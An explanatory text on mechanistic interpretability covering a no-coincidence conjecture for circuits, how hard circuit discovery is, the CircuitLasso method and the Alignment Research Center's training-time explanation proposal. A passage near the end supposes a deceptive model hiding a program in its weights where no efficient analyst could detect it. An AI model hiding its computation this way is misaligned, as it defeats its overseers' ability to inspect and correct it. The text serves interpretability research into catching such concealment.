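A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 of them to do so. The probability that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have none for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

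The conjecture is that a single fast program could check hints about why a circuit has this property. For every circuit with the property, the program would accept some reasonably short hint, and for at least 99% of random circuits it would reject every hint.

If the conjecture is true, this kind of coincidence always has a reason that a short hint can convey. That would make it more plausible that a trained network's surprisingly good performance also has such a reason, but it wouldn't prove this or provide a way to find the hint. If the conjecture is false, no such checking program exists, and a circuit might show striking behaviour without any short, checkable reason. Researchers who expect every trained network to have a full explanation would then lose one of their main grounds for expecting this.

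A similar conjecture for neural networks requires random networks that behave like random functions, so that a striking pattern would be unlikely by chance. Very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs only if the nonlinear function in their neurons averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. The function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU averages about 0.4 and would have to be shifted down by that amount. This condition identifies suitable networks but doesn't establish whether the conjecture is true.

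### How hard is the search?

A large model has too many possible circuits to test them all. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 10³⁰⁸. A clever method needn't try every set, but some questions about circuits are probably hard for any method.

Suppose a neuron affects a network's output only when its inputs satisfy a complicated logical formula with 100 yes/no variables. To know whether removing the neuron could ever change the output, an analyst must determine whether the formula has a solution. No known method does this quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study how hard such searches are in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites.

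This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. Programs routinely solve practical formulas with far more than 100 variables because those formulas have helpful structure, and trained networks may have such structure too. Analysts can also settle for a good circuit instead of the smallest one, and for accuracy on ordinary text instead of on every possible input.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical method of this kind, CircuitLasso. It assumes that information flows only forwards through the layers, and the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it compares. Going from 10 places to 100 multiplies the computation by about 110, while the number of possible sets of places rises from about 1,000 to 10³⁰. But finding circuits quickly doesn't guarantee that they are the smallest or that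 they hold on unusual inputs.

According to cryptographic theory, a network can also contain structure that no efficient analyst could detect, even with access to all the weights. Nina doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. If a deceptive model learned to hide a program in this way, she expects that researchers could probably still have understood it at an earlier stage of training.

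The Alignment Research Center's proposal for finding explanations also relies on access to training. Its algorithm would follow the training process and build the explanation alongside the network, using about as much computation as the training itself. A developer could do this for a new model, but someone who downloads a released model usually gets only the final weights and would have to find the explanation without the training history.
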